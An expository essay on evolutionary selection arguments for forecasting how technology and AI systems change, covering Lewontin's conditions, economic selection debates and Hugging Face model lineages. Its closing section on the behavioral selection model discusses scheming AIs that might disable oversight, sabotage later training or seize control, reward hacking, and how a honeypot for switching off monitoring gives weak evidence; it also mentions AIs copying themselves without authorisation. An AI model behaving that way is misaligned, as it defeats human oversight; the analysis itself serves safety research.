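# Evolutionary selection arguments for predicting how technology and AI systems change

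## What a selection argument claims

Many farmers who spray insecticide for years end up with insects that the spray no longer kills. The first spraying kills most of the insects in a field, but a few happen to tolerate the poison, and these produce most of the next generation. If the offspring inherit the tolerance and the farmer keeps spraying, tolerant insects become the most common kind, even though the farmer didn't want this and the insects didn't plan it. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way.

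A selection argument is a forecast of how a population will change, based on which variants last and leave copies, whatever anyone intends. A variant is a version of a thing that differs from other versions in the same population, such as an insect that tolerates a poison. Its fitness is the expected number of copies or successors it leaves in a given environment. The selecting environment is everything outside the variant that affects whether it lasts, spreads or disappears. For an insect in a sprayed field, that includes the poison, the weather and the birds.

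Biologists developed this reasoning for living things, but it doesn't depend on life, and people now apply it to firms, software and AI systems. For example, a developer's stated goal might be an AI assistant that tells users unwelcome truths. If users abandon the blunt assistants and keep the flattering ones, and developers build their next assistants from the ones users kept, a selection argument predicts more flattery. The developer's intentions still matter because they affect what it builds and withdraws from sale, but they change the prediction only if they change which variants leave successors.

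### Lewontin's three conditions

Things can come in many versions without evolving. The usual test for whether they evolve comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's theory to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

The first condition is variation, which means that the individuals in the population differ. Insects in one field, for example, differ in how much poison they can tolerate. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers, which have differed in speed, security and features such as pop-up blocking.

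The second is differential fitness, meaning some variants leave more successors than others. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population grows. Evolution therefore doesn't require competition for something scarce, though such competition is common. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a large head start over other browsers because Microsoft stopped users from removing it and some websites required it. It still lost its users as more sites failed to work in it, while Google's Chrome spread.

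The third condition is heredity, the tendency of copies or successors to resemble what they came from. Lewontin left the mechanism open, since a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through teaching. In software, programmers make each new release of Chrome by editing the code of the last one. A software design can also pass to a rival, as when Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

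Lewontin describes a test-tube experiment that shows all three conditions. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme's occasional mistakes produced mutants. One mutant resisted an inhibitor, a chemical that slows the copying. With the inhibitor present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes.

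From these figures we can forecast that, with the inhibitor present, the ratio of mutant to original grows by a factor of 2^(t/2.0 − t/4.1) over t minutes, provided that no ingredient runs out. If the mutant starts as 1 per cent of the molecules, it makes up about 26 per cent after 20 minutes and about 92 per cent after 40. Without the inhibitor it stays at 1 per cent. The molecule and its heredity are the same, but the second condition no longer holds, so a variant can only be called "fitter" for a specified environment.

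Lewontin's principles make most sense as a conditional statement, not as a claim that any particular population is evolving. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* makes this point: if the conditions hold, change follows. Lewontin's 1970 version of the third principle requires fitness itself to be heritable, while a 1985 version requires only that offspring resemble their parents. The 1970 wording covers the case where individuals that carry two different versions of a gene do best, and the population settles into a stable mixture of both. Selection continues, but parents with high fitness no longer have offspring with higher fitness than average. Fitness is therefore no longer heritable, and the mixture stops changing.

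Philosophers of biology still argue about the conditions. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), researchers generally accept Lewontin's recipe as a reasonable summary, and most challenges concern genetic drift, which is change in a population through chance alone. Because a variant can become common through luck, a design's popularity is weak evidence that it was fitter than its rivals.

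Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, loosens the third condition, which he calls retention. In his version, a new system need only resemble an earlier one, and no parent has to reproduce. Even a model trained from scratch would qualify if the company reuses an older architecture, dataset or training environment. This seems a fair reading of the logic, but it makes the test very easy to pass. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's criteria are minimal and that populations can satisfy them to very different degrees.

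### Replicators and interactors

In the test tube, a single molecule had two roles. The enzyme copied it, and its make-up affected how fast it was copied. More often, the two roles belong to different things. An insect's genes pass to the next generation, but the poison acts on the whole insect.

The biologist Richard Dawkins called anything that passes on its structure through copies a replicator. The philosopher David Hull proposed the word interactor in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in such a way that some replicators leave more copies than others. For a browser, the code is the replicator and the program running on someone's computer is the interactor. For an AI model, the natural candidate for the replicator is the file of weights, the numbers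 that training has set, and the interactor is the assistant or agent that people deal with.

Users and buyers judge the interactor, but they keep or discard the replicator, including everything in it that they never saw in action. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) therefore warn that as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to evaluate them by their outward behaviour, which limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. This example shows that breeding without such knowledge can go well, but not that a breeder would notice a fault that appears once in a million cases.

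### Natural and artificial selection

Darwin introduced natural selection by analogy with artificial selection, as *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts. A breeder chooses which animals will mate, with some result in mind, and over the generations the animals come closer to it. In natural selection, the environment determines which animals reproduce, without anyone choosing, and the change is usually much slower.

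Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so meeting them does not show whether a population will come to suit anyone's wishes. Selection is not artificial just because people are involved. The farmer who sprays is a large part of the insects' environment, but does not choose the tolerant ones as parents. Browsers fall somewhere in between. Each user chooses a browser and each company chooses which features to add, but no one chooses the resulting mix of browsers on the market. Much of the argument over AI is about where its development falls on this scale.

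### Literal claims and analogies

Writers on technology use evolutionary language in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some claim literally that a population of machines is evolving. Others draw an analogy, saying that another process, such as engineering or training a model, resembles evolution in a specific respect.

A literal selection claim requires that a particular population meet Lewontin's conditions. Whoever makes the claim has to name the things that vary and show that the differences affect how many successors each one leaves and that the successors inherit those differences. Copying alone is not enough, because selection cannot act on identical programs. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and they acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence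 of evolution". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

The conditions also have to form a loop, in which what happens to one generation changes the make-up of the next. Boudry denies that language models are in such a loop for deception, because he thinks a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is probably too strong. Hendrycks points out that a product can win users just by appearing useful, and if developers base the next model on the versions that users liked, a habit of misleading people could spread that way. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the literal claim depends on the answer.

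An analogy with evolution requires less proof in one way, since the process being compared with evolution may have no population and no heredity. But anyone who offers one has to say how the two processes are alike, and the conclusion must depend on that likeness and not on something that only one of them has. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research about work by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, contains a good example. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects, so manipulation does not require superior intelligence. One virus is enough to show that, but it is no evidence that AI systems will come to manipulate people. The virus owes its abilities to a long history of selection in its hosts, and whether AI systems will have such a history depends on whether they literally undergo selection.

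The same release compares controlling the reproduction of AI systems to using pesticides, in that imperfect control will favour whatever escapes it. The analogy is a sensible reason to worry, but it holds as a literal forecast only if AI systems differ in their ability to escape and those that escape pass this ability on.

One example can contain both a literal claim and an analogy. Users literally kept some browsers and abandoned others, and code passed from version to version. Hendrycks also compares the features that Chrome acquired to the new traits that organisms develop, but this resemblance is loose. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas engineers add features they expect people to want. A forecast that relied on small, blind changes could therefore fail for browsers even though they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions.

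### A short history

Selection arguments about machines are almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler proposed that "subservience to the use of man" does among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants. He also saw signs of heredity in the useless parts that some machines had kept from older designs. He expected machines to hold supremacy over the world one day, though he acknowledged that they still depended entirely on people to reproduce. He also thought watches might drive clocks to extinction, which has not happened. Boudry and Friederich note that many early predictions of this sort assumed that evolution pushes life towards ever greater perfection, an assumption they call outdated.

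Economists took up the idea in the twentieth century. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms that make a profit survive in the market, whatever their owners were trying to do. Sidney Winter later objected that the theory lacked heredity, because Alchian had not explained how firms hold on to successful behaviour or how others copy it. Richard Nelson and Winter supplied it in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, persist from year to year, and other firms imitate the profitable ones.

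In 2023 Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions to AI and concluded that competition would favour selfish systems. In 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they warn that such systems may soon emerge. Boudry replied in the same journal in July 2026. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but disagrees with them about how close it is.

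### The questions to answer

Making or checking a selection argument about a technology involves working through a series of questions. Their order matters because a wrong answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Which things make up the population, and do they meet Lewontin's conditions well enough to evolve?
2. Does the prediction concern the goals of the systems, their behaviour or their physical parts?
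3. If it concerns the parts, what physical conditions do those parts need, and would selection favour parts that help to create them?
4. Who or what does the selecting?
5. Which traits does that selecting environment favour?
6. How fast will the population change, and could error correction, the detection and repair of faulty copies, stop the change?
7. Which existing functions could serve a new use, as in exaptation, where a feature takes on a function other than the one that selection or a designer gave it?
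8. Does the history of technology bear out the biological comparisons in the argument?
9. If the argument likens the training of an AI model to natural selection, are the two alike in the respect that matters?
10. How much can the argument predict, and which observations would count against it?

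## Checking that there is a population that can evolve

When someone says "AI is evolving", the population they mean could be one company's successive models, the modified versions that outsiders make from a published model, the instructions that people write for AI agents, or the machines in a data centre. These populations change in different ways, and a forecast that holds for one can fail for another.

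Four questions settle most cases:

1. What are the variants, and how many are there at the same time?
2. What copies or replaces each one?
3. What do the copies or replacements keep from what came before?
4. Do some variants last longer or spread further because of their own properties, or because of luck?

The fourth is usually the hardest. If a property helps, variants that have it should do well repeatedly, in separate places and with different owners.

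### Four candidates

A laboratory's flagship models are a poor candidate, although most people think of them first. They appear one at a time, so there is hardly a population. They also don't reproduce. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other language models and making slightly altered copies of itself. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current language models as showing "persistence without descent": developers retrain and update them, and the improvements accumulate, but no model has offspring. Luck is also hard to rule out, because each release differs from the last in many ways at once. Counting the flagships of all companies gives more variants, but still not many.

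Open-weight models are a more promising candidate for a population that can evolve. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. There are hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned descendants, and each starts from an exact copy of its parent's weights.

An AI agent is a model with instructions (the prompt) and access to other programs (its tools). Prompts and tool descriptions are mostly text, so people can copy them perfectly, edit them in seconds and paste parts of one into another. If a company scores its agents and reuses the prompts of the best ones, it has a population that meets Lewontin's conditions. But a prompt may work well only with a particular model, and its success will then end when the company switches models.

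With chips and servers, we have to distinguish the design from the physical unit. Chips don't reproduce. When one wears out, a factory makes its replacement from a design, and the replacement resembles the old chip only if the owner orders the same kind again.

| Candidate | Variants | What copies or replaces them | What carries over | Properties or luck? | Can it evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
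| One laboratory's flagship models | A short series | Developers build a successor | Data, code, methods, sometimes weights | Too few cases to tell | Barely |
| Fine-tuned descendants of open-weight models | Hundreds of thousands | Users download and retrain them | Most of what the parent's weights encode | Both; fame and timing matter | Yes |
| Agent prompts and tools | As many as people care to write | People or agents copy and edit text | Nearly everything, often in pieces | Testable, but depends on the model | Yes, if someone reuses the successful ones |
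| Chips and servers (units) | Many units of a few makes | The owner buys a replacement | Nothing, unless records guide the next order | Testable from failure rates | Only by lasting |
| Chips and servers (designs) | Few | Engineers revise the design | Most of the design | Sales also depend on price and supply | Yes, slowly |

### More and less Darwinian populations

A "yes" in the table can mean anything from a clear case of Darwinian evolution to a marginal one. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, places populations between these extremes along several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich apply this scheme to AI and list four of the dimensions.

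The first is copying fidelity. Selection needs copies that are accurate but not perfect. In cells with a nucleus, proofreading and repair keep the error rate at or below about one in ten billion DNA letters per generation. If errors are too common, a population loses improvements as fast as it finds them. Rudy Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* calls the rate at which this begins the error threshold. Most computer viruses have the opposite problem, since they copy themselves without any source of variation. Digital copying is so accurate that most variation in AI systems probably comes from changes people make on purpose, though Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes this clear.

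A fitness landscape is a map on which similar designs lie close together and the height of each point is its fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design has a small effect on fitness, so a population can climb by small steps. On a rugged one, a single change can ruin a good design. Arthur illustrates the difficulty with a word puzzle. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four steps if any string of letters is allowed. If every step has to be a real word, his route takes five (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and some pairs of words may have no route at all. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by designing the final version from scratch, which is one reason Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI will evolve by small modifications.

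Reproductive specialisation means that only some parts of a system contribute to the next generation. In animals, only eggs and sperm do, so offspring don't inherit a mutation in a parent's skin cell. Flagship models are roughly similar, because what an assistant picks up in a conversation is lost unless the developer uses the conversation in later training. Rainey compares such retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what a parent acquired during its life.

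The last dimension is how much a variant's success depends on its intrinsic features rather than on luck. Open-weight models may score only moderately here. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, ranks models by a trending score, so a model that gets attention early may get more regardless of its quality.

According to *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020), Godfrey-Smith uses these scores to decide how much selection can explain. Selection can explain where new traits came from if a population scores high on most dimensions, but with middling scores it can explain only why some existing variants became more common than others. The same limit should apply to forecasts. The prediction that coding models will crowd out poetry models among a base model's descendants is modest, because it concerns variants that already exist. A prediction that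 those descendants will gradually build up an ability to avoid deletion needs a far more Darwinian population to support it, because that trait is new and complex.

### Horizontal transfer

A family tree shows traits passing only from parent to offspring. In horizontal transfer, heritable material passes between existing individuals. Bacteria often pick up genes from neighbours that are not their parents. Companies do the same when they copy a competitor's feature, as do agent developers when they paste someone else's tool description into their own agent. If we draw a line for every such transfer, the tree becomes a network.

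A merged model combines two or more existing models, so it has more than one parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares this to sexual reproduction. Merges are still much rarer than other kinds of derived model on Hugging Face. If merges become popular, Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all the models there could end up connected in a single network.

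Boudry and Friederich say natural selection "loses traction" as lineages tangle. This is right for arguments that track lineages, but a selection argument can still work if it tracks the trait. Suppose 10 per cent of a company's agents use a prompting trick that halves an agent's chance of being kept for the next round. If traits pass only from parent to offspring, the trick's share falls to about 5 per cent after one round. Now suppose the owners of a fifth of the agents without the trick copy it because it looks clever. Its share rises to about 24 per cent, whereas a prediction based only on which agents survived would have had it fall.

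Biologists meet the same problem in animals that get their microbes from their surroundings instead of from their parents. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, consider a lethal mutation in such an animal. The host's fitness falls to zero, but its microbes can live freely or move to another host. Because host and microbes don't share a fate, Zhang and Li deny that the combination is a proper unit of selection. An agent and its borrowed tools are in much the same position. Horizontal transfer can also change how fast a population evolves, which is separate from whether it evolves at all.

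### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues looked for heredity in a real population of AI models. They collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the recorded links between parent and derived models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derived models over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, but only two of them have children. Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

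*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7 per cent of model downloads on Hugging Face went to models that were two or more rounds of modification away from their base model. Traits have therefore had little opportunity to build up over many generations in most commercially important models.

To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues used the metadata on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. They turned each model's metadata into a list of word frequencies, counted rare words more heavily, and scored how closely the lists matched from 0 to 1. They found the same general pattern with two other measures, and when they applied all three to the model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. They did not compare the models' weights, so the study shows how similar the descriptions are, which may differ from how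 similar the models are.

Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which can happen only if they tend to change in the same way. Random mutation would leave siblings closer to their parent than to each other. If each child changed 15 per cent of its parent's traits at random, it would match the parent on 85 per cent, but two siblings would match on only about 72 per cent (0.85 × 0.85), plus a few chance agreements.

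The individual traits show what those changes were:

- **Licences** changed in about 15 per cent of parent–child pairs, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones, sometimes against the terms of the parent's licence.
- **Languages** narrowed from many to a few, and usually to English.
- **Documentation** shrank. A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30 per cent of derived models had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.
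- **Tasks** changed in 23 per cent of pairs, roughly from extracting features of data, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning.

Laufer and colleagues call these trends drifts (unrelated to genetic drift, which is random) and suggest that they reflect market pressures and developers' habits. The trends show how developers alter a model when they make a new one from it. They are not evidence of selection, because the study did not test whether the traits that became common also gave models more descendants. For languages, selection may even run against the trend, because the base models with large families tend to support many languages. Extrapolating the trend to predict that multilingual models will die out would be a mistake, since each new multilingual base model starts another family.

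Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from the software that fills in their pages. The paper acknowledges that changes to the website affect what developers report. Even so, this is better evidence than most selection arguments about AI have. It establishes variation and some heredity, at least in what developers write about their models, but it does not show whether the models differ in fitness.

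### Lasting without reproducing

Servers don't reproduce, and when one fails its owner repairs or replaces it. Whether such things can evolve depends on what natural selection requires, which philosophers of biology have long disputed. Dawkins thought it required replicators. Other accounts require only reproduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* explains. A third group thinks it is enough for some things to last longer than others.

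A population can change in a predictable direction without any reproduction. For example, a data centre might have 1,000 servers of each of two makes, with 10 per cent of the first make and 20 per cent of the second failing each year. If nobody replaces them, the first make's share of the working servers rises from half to 64 per cent in five years and 91 per cent in twenty. But by then only about 130 of the 2,000 servers still work, and none of them is better than it was at the start.

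The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard defends persistence with the example of the quaking aspen, as Papale recounts. What looks like a forest of aspens can be a single plant, whose trunks grow from shared roots and which survives for thousands of years. In Bouchard's view it evolves because some of its parts outlast others, even if it never has offspring. Papale replies that a trunk which sends up new trunks is reproducing, so the example doesn't do without reproduction after all. (The argument from physical parts, discussed later, treats a single AI as a population in a similar way.)

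Ford Doolittle and his co-authors go further, with the slogan "It's the song, not the singer". They allow for a pattern that persists while the things that carry it change. For example, the modern nitrogen cycle has lasted for around 2.7 billion years, though the species that carry it out have changed greatly. A data centre could likewise keep its layout long after its owner had replaced every machine in it.

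The difficulty is that the population of servers keeps shrinking. Bourrat (2013), in *From Survivors to Replicators*, used computer models to show that selection can occur without reproduction or heredity. But he accepts that such populations usually die out before they develop complex adaptations, and that they need some form of reproduction to keep going. Papale thinks a weaker condition than reproduction is enough. In his view, minimal selection can occur in a population that has memory, meaning that its later make-up reflects its earlier one, and variation that affects fitness. To produce adaptations, the population also needs regeneration, meaning some way of replacing lost members. Neither memory nor regeneration has to involve parents.

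Mathieu Charbonneau had made a similar case in *Populations without Reproduction*. In one of his thought experiments, a researcher makes bacteria that cannot reproduce and exposes them to a poison. She records the number of survivors of each type in a spreadsheet, then makes a new batch with the types in the same proportions as the survivors. After enough rounds, the most resistant type dominates, although no bacterium has reproduced. A company's purchasing department does much the same with servers when it uses failure records to decide how many of each type to buy next.

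Zhang and Li disagree. They argue that standard accounts already allow weak selection through persistence, so the dispute is about complex adaptations that build up over time. In their view Charbonneau's bacteria don't show this, because one batch doesn't descend from another and the researcher does nearly all the work of producing the adaptation. They compare the case to calling someone a good swimmer when people underwater are making all her movements for her. They also think that memory, as Charbonneau and Papale define it, excludes clear cases of evolution. Suppose half a population is black and half is white, and black individuals have three offspring each while white ones have one. The black share rises to 75 per cent in one generation, so the new population doesn't resemble the old one closely enough to meet the definition.

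The swimmer objection matters less for a forecast about servers than it does in biology. If the purchasing department keeps ordering whatever lasted longest, durable makes will take over, no matter what we credit for the trend. But the objection shows that the forecast is fragile, since the trend ends when the department changes its rule. It also suggests that new abilities will come from the engineers, not from the servers' survival. Zhang and Li limit their conclusion to biology and leave open whether cultural evolution needs reproduction.

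Arthur's challenge is more radical, because he drops the population as well. He uses Dawkins's example of a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, that opens only on one phrase. Spinning all the wheels at once takes 26^23 tries on average, or about 10^25 years at one try per second. The search is much faster if each correct letter stays in place once it turns up, even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces. With p = 1/26 as the chance of getting a letter right and L = 23 wheels, the expected number of tries is L/p − (L − 1), or 576 (about ten minutes), if the letters must come right in a fixed order. If they can come right in any order, it is roughly (ln L + 0.58)/p, or 97.

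From this he derives three conditions for cumulative selection: a thing's features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and variation stays below the error threshold. He accepts that biologists may reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce, so part of the dispute is about words. The conditions are still useful for machines that people repair. A single machine could slowly become more durable if a technician replaces failed parts with whatever spares are available and leaves working parts alone, but nothing accumulates if every replacement is identical to the part that failed. The lock makes this look easier than it is, because every correct letter stays in place as soon as it appears. In a real machine, a better part has to help by itself, before the other improvements arrive.

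## Choosing the level: goals, behaviour or physical parts

We can describe an AI agent by what it is trying to achieve, by what it does, or by the hardware and stored code it consists of. All three can be true at once, but they support different forecasts. For example, a company's agents may behave quite differently from last year's even though their stated goal and servers have stayed the same.

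### The case for each level

Goals are most useful for predicting systems that plan well. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though hardly anyone can guess its next move, because it looks for moves that lead to a win and is good at finding them. We can even predict something about a capable planner without knowing its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that planners with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. This claim is called instrumental convergence. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, the AI safety researcher Remmelt Ellen gives the example of an AI that produces more computing hardware so that it can simulate the future more accurately.

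One commenter on Ellen's post argues that a planner would also outpace selection, since engineering already works much faster than evolution. Ellen replies that speed isn't the only thing that counts. People designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't clean or repair itself. The commenter's point is a good reason to start with goals when a system plans ahead and tracks the effects of its actions, but a weaker one when the system doesn't notice most of the effects that matter.

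Goals are hard to identify. A stated goal is easy to look up, but an agent prompted to be honest may not be guided by honesty in what it does.

Behaviour is easier to observe than goals, and users and managers respond to it, so a motive that never affects a system's actions can't affect whether they keep the system. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found that a population of agents came to fit the market's payment rule although nobody had told the agents the rule.

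Physical parts matter because software lasts only while something stores it and supplies the power to run it. However good it is, a program written for a chip that no one makes any more will disappear with the last working machines unless someone rewrites it. Parts are therefore the natural level for forecasting which machines and files will still exist in ten years. The next section examines substrate-needs convergence, a much stronger claim by Ellen and Forrest Landry about the conditions that an AI's parts will come to create.

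### Alchian's firms

The classic argument for predicting survivors without knowing their goals comes from economics. Alchian argued that firms can't follow the textbook rule of maximising profit when outcomes are uncertain. If one plan has a higher average return and another has a narrower range of outcomes, a manager can prefer either, but neither is the plan that "maximises profit". Afterwards, however, it is clear which firms made money, and on his account that alone decides which ones survive.

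To see how much this could explain, Alchian began with a world in which nobody has foresight. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be once the other cars have run out of fuel, without knowing anything about the drivers. If the petrol moves to another road, stranded cars there start up again and the pattern of traffic changes, though no driver has changed course. The drivers who are still moving were lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise.

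Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show that even a long record of success may be luck. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. (The usual approximation for the share of pairs left after n tosses, √(2/πn), gives slightly fewer, about 80 and 8.) So we can't infer skill from a firm's survival for a hundred years unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

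Alchian's most practical example concerns wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm comes to use less labour even if no firm has changed anything. He concluded that motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary" for the economist's prediction to come true.

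Alchian thought real managers copy firms that do well rather than act at random, and that they sometimes innovate by accident because they copy badly. They also experiment, but trial and error may not lead them to the best option. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down.

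The resulting forecast is modest because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, and the survivors may all be far from the best possible firm. How common a type of firm becomes also depends on whether anyone tries it, and we can use the environment to predict only what happens after someone does.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, when he used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe work by Dutta and Radner that counts against this. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to its owners limits the reserves it keeps, and a long enough run of losses will then bankrupt it. The rules that give a firm the best chance of long-term survival therefore differ from those that maximise expected profit. In that case, knowing that a firm pursues profit perfectly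 is a poor guide to whether it will last.

### Penrose's objection

In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose attacked the use of biological analogies in theories of the firm. She argued that managers consciously seek profit, and that a theory that ignores their motives omits a main cause of what firms do. She also thought that firms deliberately change the environment that Alchian said selects them. Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* that part of her worry was political. She thought talk of natural laws "diverts attention from the importance of human decisions and motives" and makes the growth of big firms look inevitable.

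Alchian replied in 1953 that the biology was only an illustration. This seems right, since the Chicago example works without biology. He also didn't deny that people choose deliberately. Deliberate choice mainly affects which variants appear. If every driver buys a map that shows the petrol stations, the economist is still right about where the traffic will be, but most drivers now complete the journey instead of a lucky few.

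Penrose's reply the same year was stronger. According to Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, she argued that Alchian's result needs intense competition, and that he could not justify assuming it in a world where firms act at random. Garcia Gojon gives an example with two firms that each choose among nine combinations of inputs and outputs. A new firm that chooses at random replaces any firm that makes a loss, while firms that make a profit or break even carry on as before. In the long run, both firms earn the maximum profit in only 16 per cent of cases. They earn less than the maximum in 52 per cent and break even in 32 per cent. This is a serious problem for Friedman's version. It does less harm to Alchian's, because he never claimed that the survivors would be the best possible firms, but his method can predict little when competition is weak.

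The strongest objection is that people and firms can change their environment. In the Chicago example, drivers might telephone ahead and persuade an oil company to open stations on their road. Penrose found a real case when she studied the Hercules Powder Company, a chemicals firm, in the summer of 1954. Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, describes how Hercules had developed a cellulose gum during the Second World War to replace a lubricant it could no longer get. The company was sure the gum had other uses but didn't know what they were, so it advertised in the trade press and challenged customers to find some. Soon firms in many industries were buying it. An economist who had listed the existing markets for Hercules's products would have missed this one, because it didn't exist until the company looked for buyers.

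A firm can also change its environment without meaning to. Blume and Easley report that in models with fixed prices, selection works much as Alchian expected, because one type of firm is always the fittest. In a full model of the economy, prices and the ranking of firms by profitability both depend on which firms have grown. The mix of firms may never stabilise, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

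Penrose's objection succeeds against any forecast that treats the selecting environment as fixed when the variants are big enough to change it. But the forecaster doesn't always need to know their motives, because prices respond to what firms buy and sell, whatever the firms intended. Motives become hard to ignore when a firm can work out how to change its environment and has the means to do so. Penrose later softened her position and praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

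### The behavioral selection model

With AI systems, people often want to know less about which system will survive than about what the survivor will do once it is in use. The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to connect the two. One of them explains it further in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model is about cognitive patterns, which we can think of as the goals, habits and other recurring kinds of processing inside an AI that drive its actions. It works like this:

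1. A cognitive pattern causes the AI to act in a certain way during training.
2. The action has consequences. For example, some code passes its tests, and the scoring program gives a reward.
3. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, and so strengthens the patterns that caused them. Other patterns fade.
4. Developers deploy the trained AI, and the patterns that remain drive its behaviour in the outside world.

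Mallen and Shlegeris draw these steps as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. One possible effect of a pattern's actions is that the pattern itself has influence in deployment. To predict an AI's motivations, we look for the patterns whose actions in training do the most to cause that effect.

Quite different motivations fit this description:

- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
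- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything. They seek influence in deployment because it gives them power to pursue that goal later.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that only works on the test cases.

If one way of behaving scores best in training, the best-adapted version of each motivation will produce it. For example, all of them would exploit a flaw in the scoring program (reward hacking). The behaviour is therefore no evidence about which motivation an AI has. Suppose we start with a 75 per cent probability that the AI is a kludge, 20 per cent that it is a fitness-seeker and 5 per cent that it is a schemer. If each type is almost certain to behave in the way we observe, then by Bayes' rule these probabilities barely change, however much training we watch.

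We can learn more only from situations in which the motivations lead to different actions. Suppose an AI sees an apparent chance to switch off its monitoring. We might think a schemer would take the chance only half the time, because it might suspect a test, and AIs with other motivations 1 per cent of the time. If the AI leaves the monitoring on, the probability that it is a schemer falls from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, so one well-behaved response is some evidence against scheming but far from conclusive.

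The differences matter most after deployment. A schemer might disable oversight, interfere with the training of later models or eventually try to take control from people. A capable reward-seeker might find unanticipated ways of getting reward, including manipulation. A kludge is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar strategy competently, because its aims suit the tasks it trained on. The follow-up post compares this to human motives such as curiosity, a taste for risk and the desire for status, which all helped some of our ancestors but today lead people into very different lives.

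This shows a limit of Alchian's argument. His economist could ignore motives because he wanted to know which firms would survive in a given environment. To predict what the survivors will do in a new environment, he would have to consider motives.

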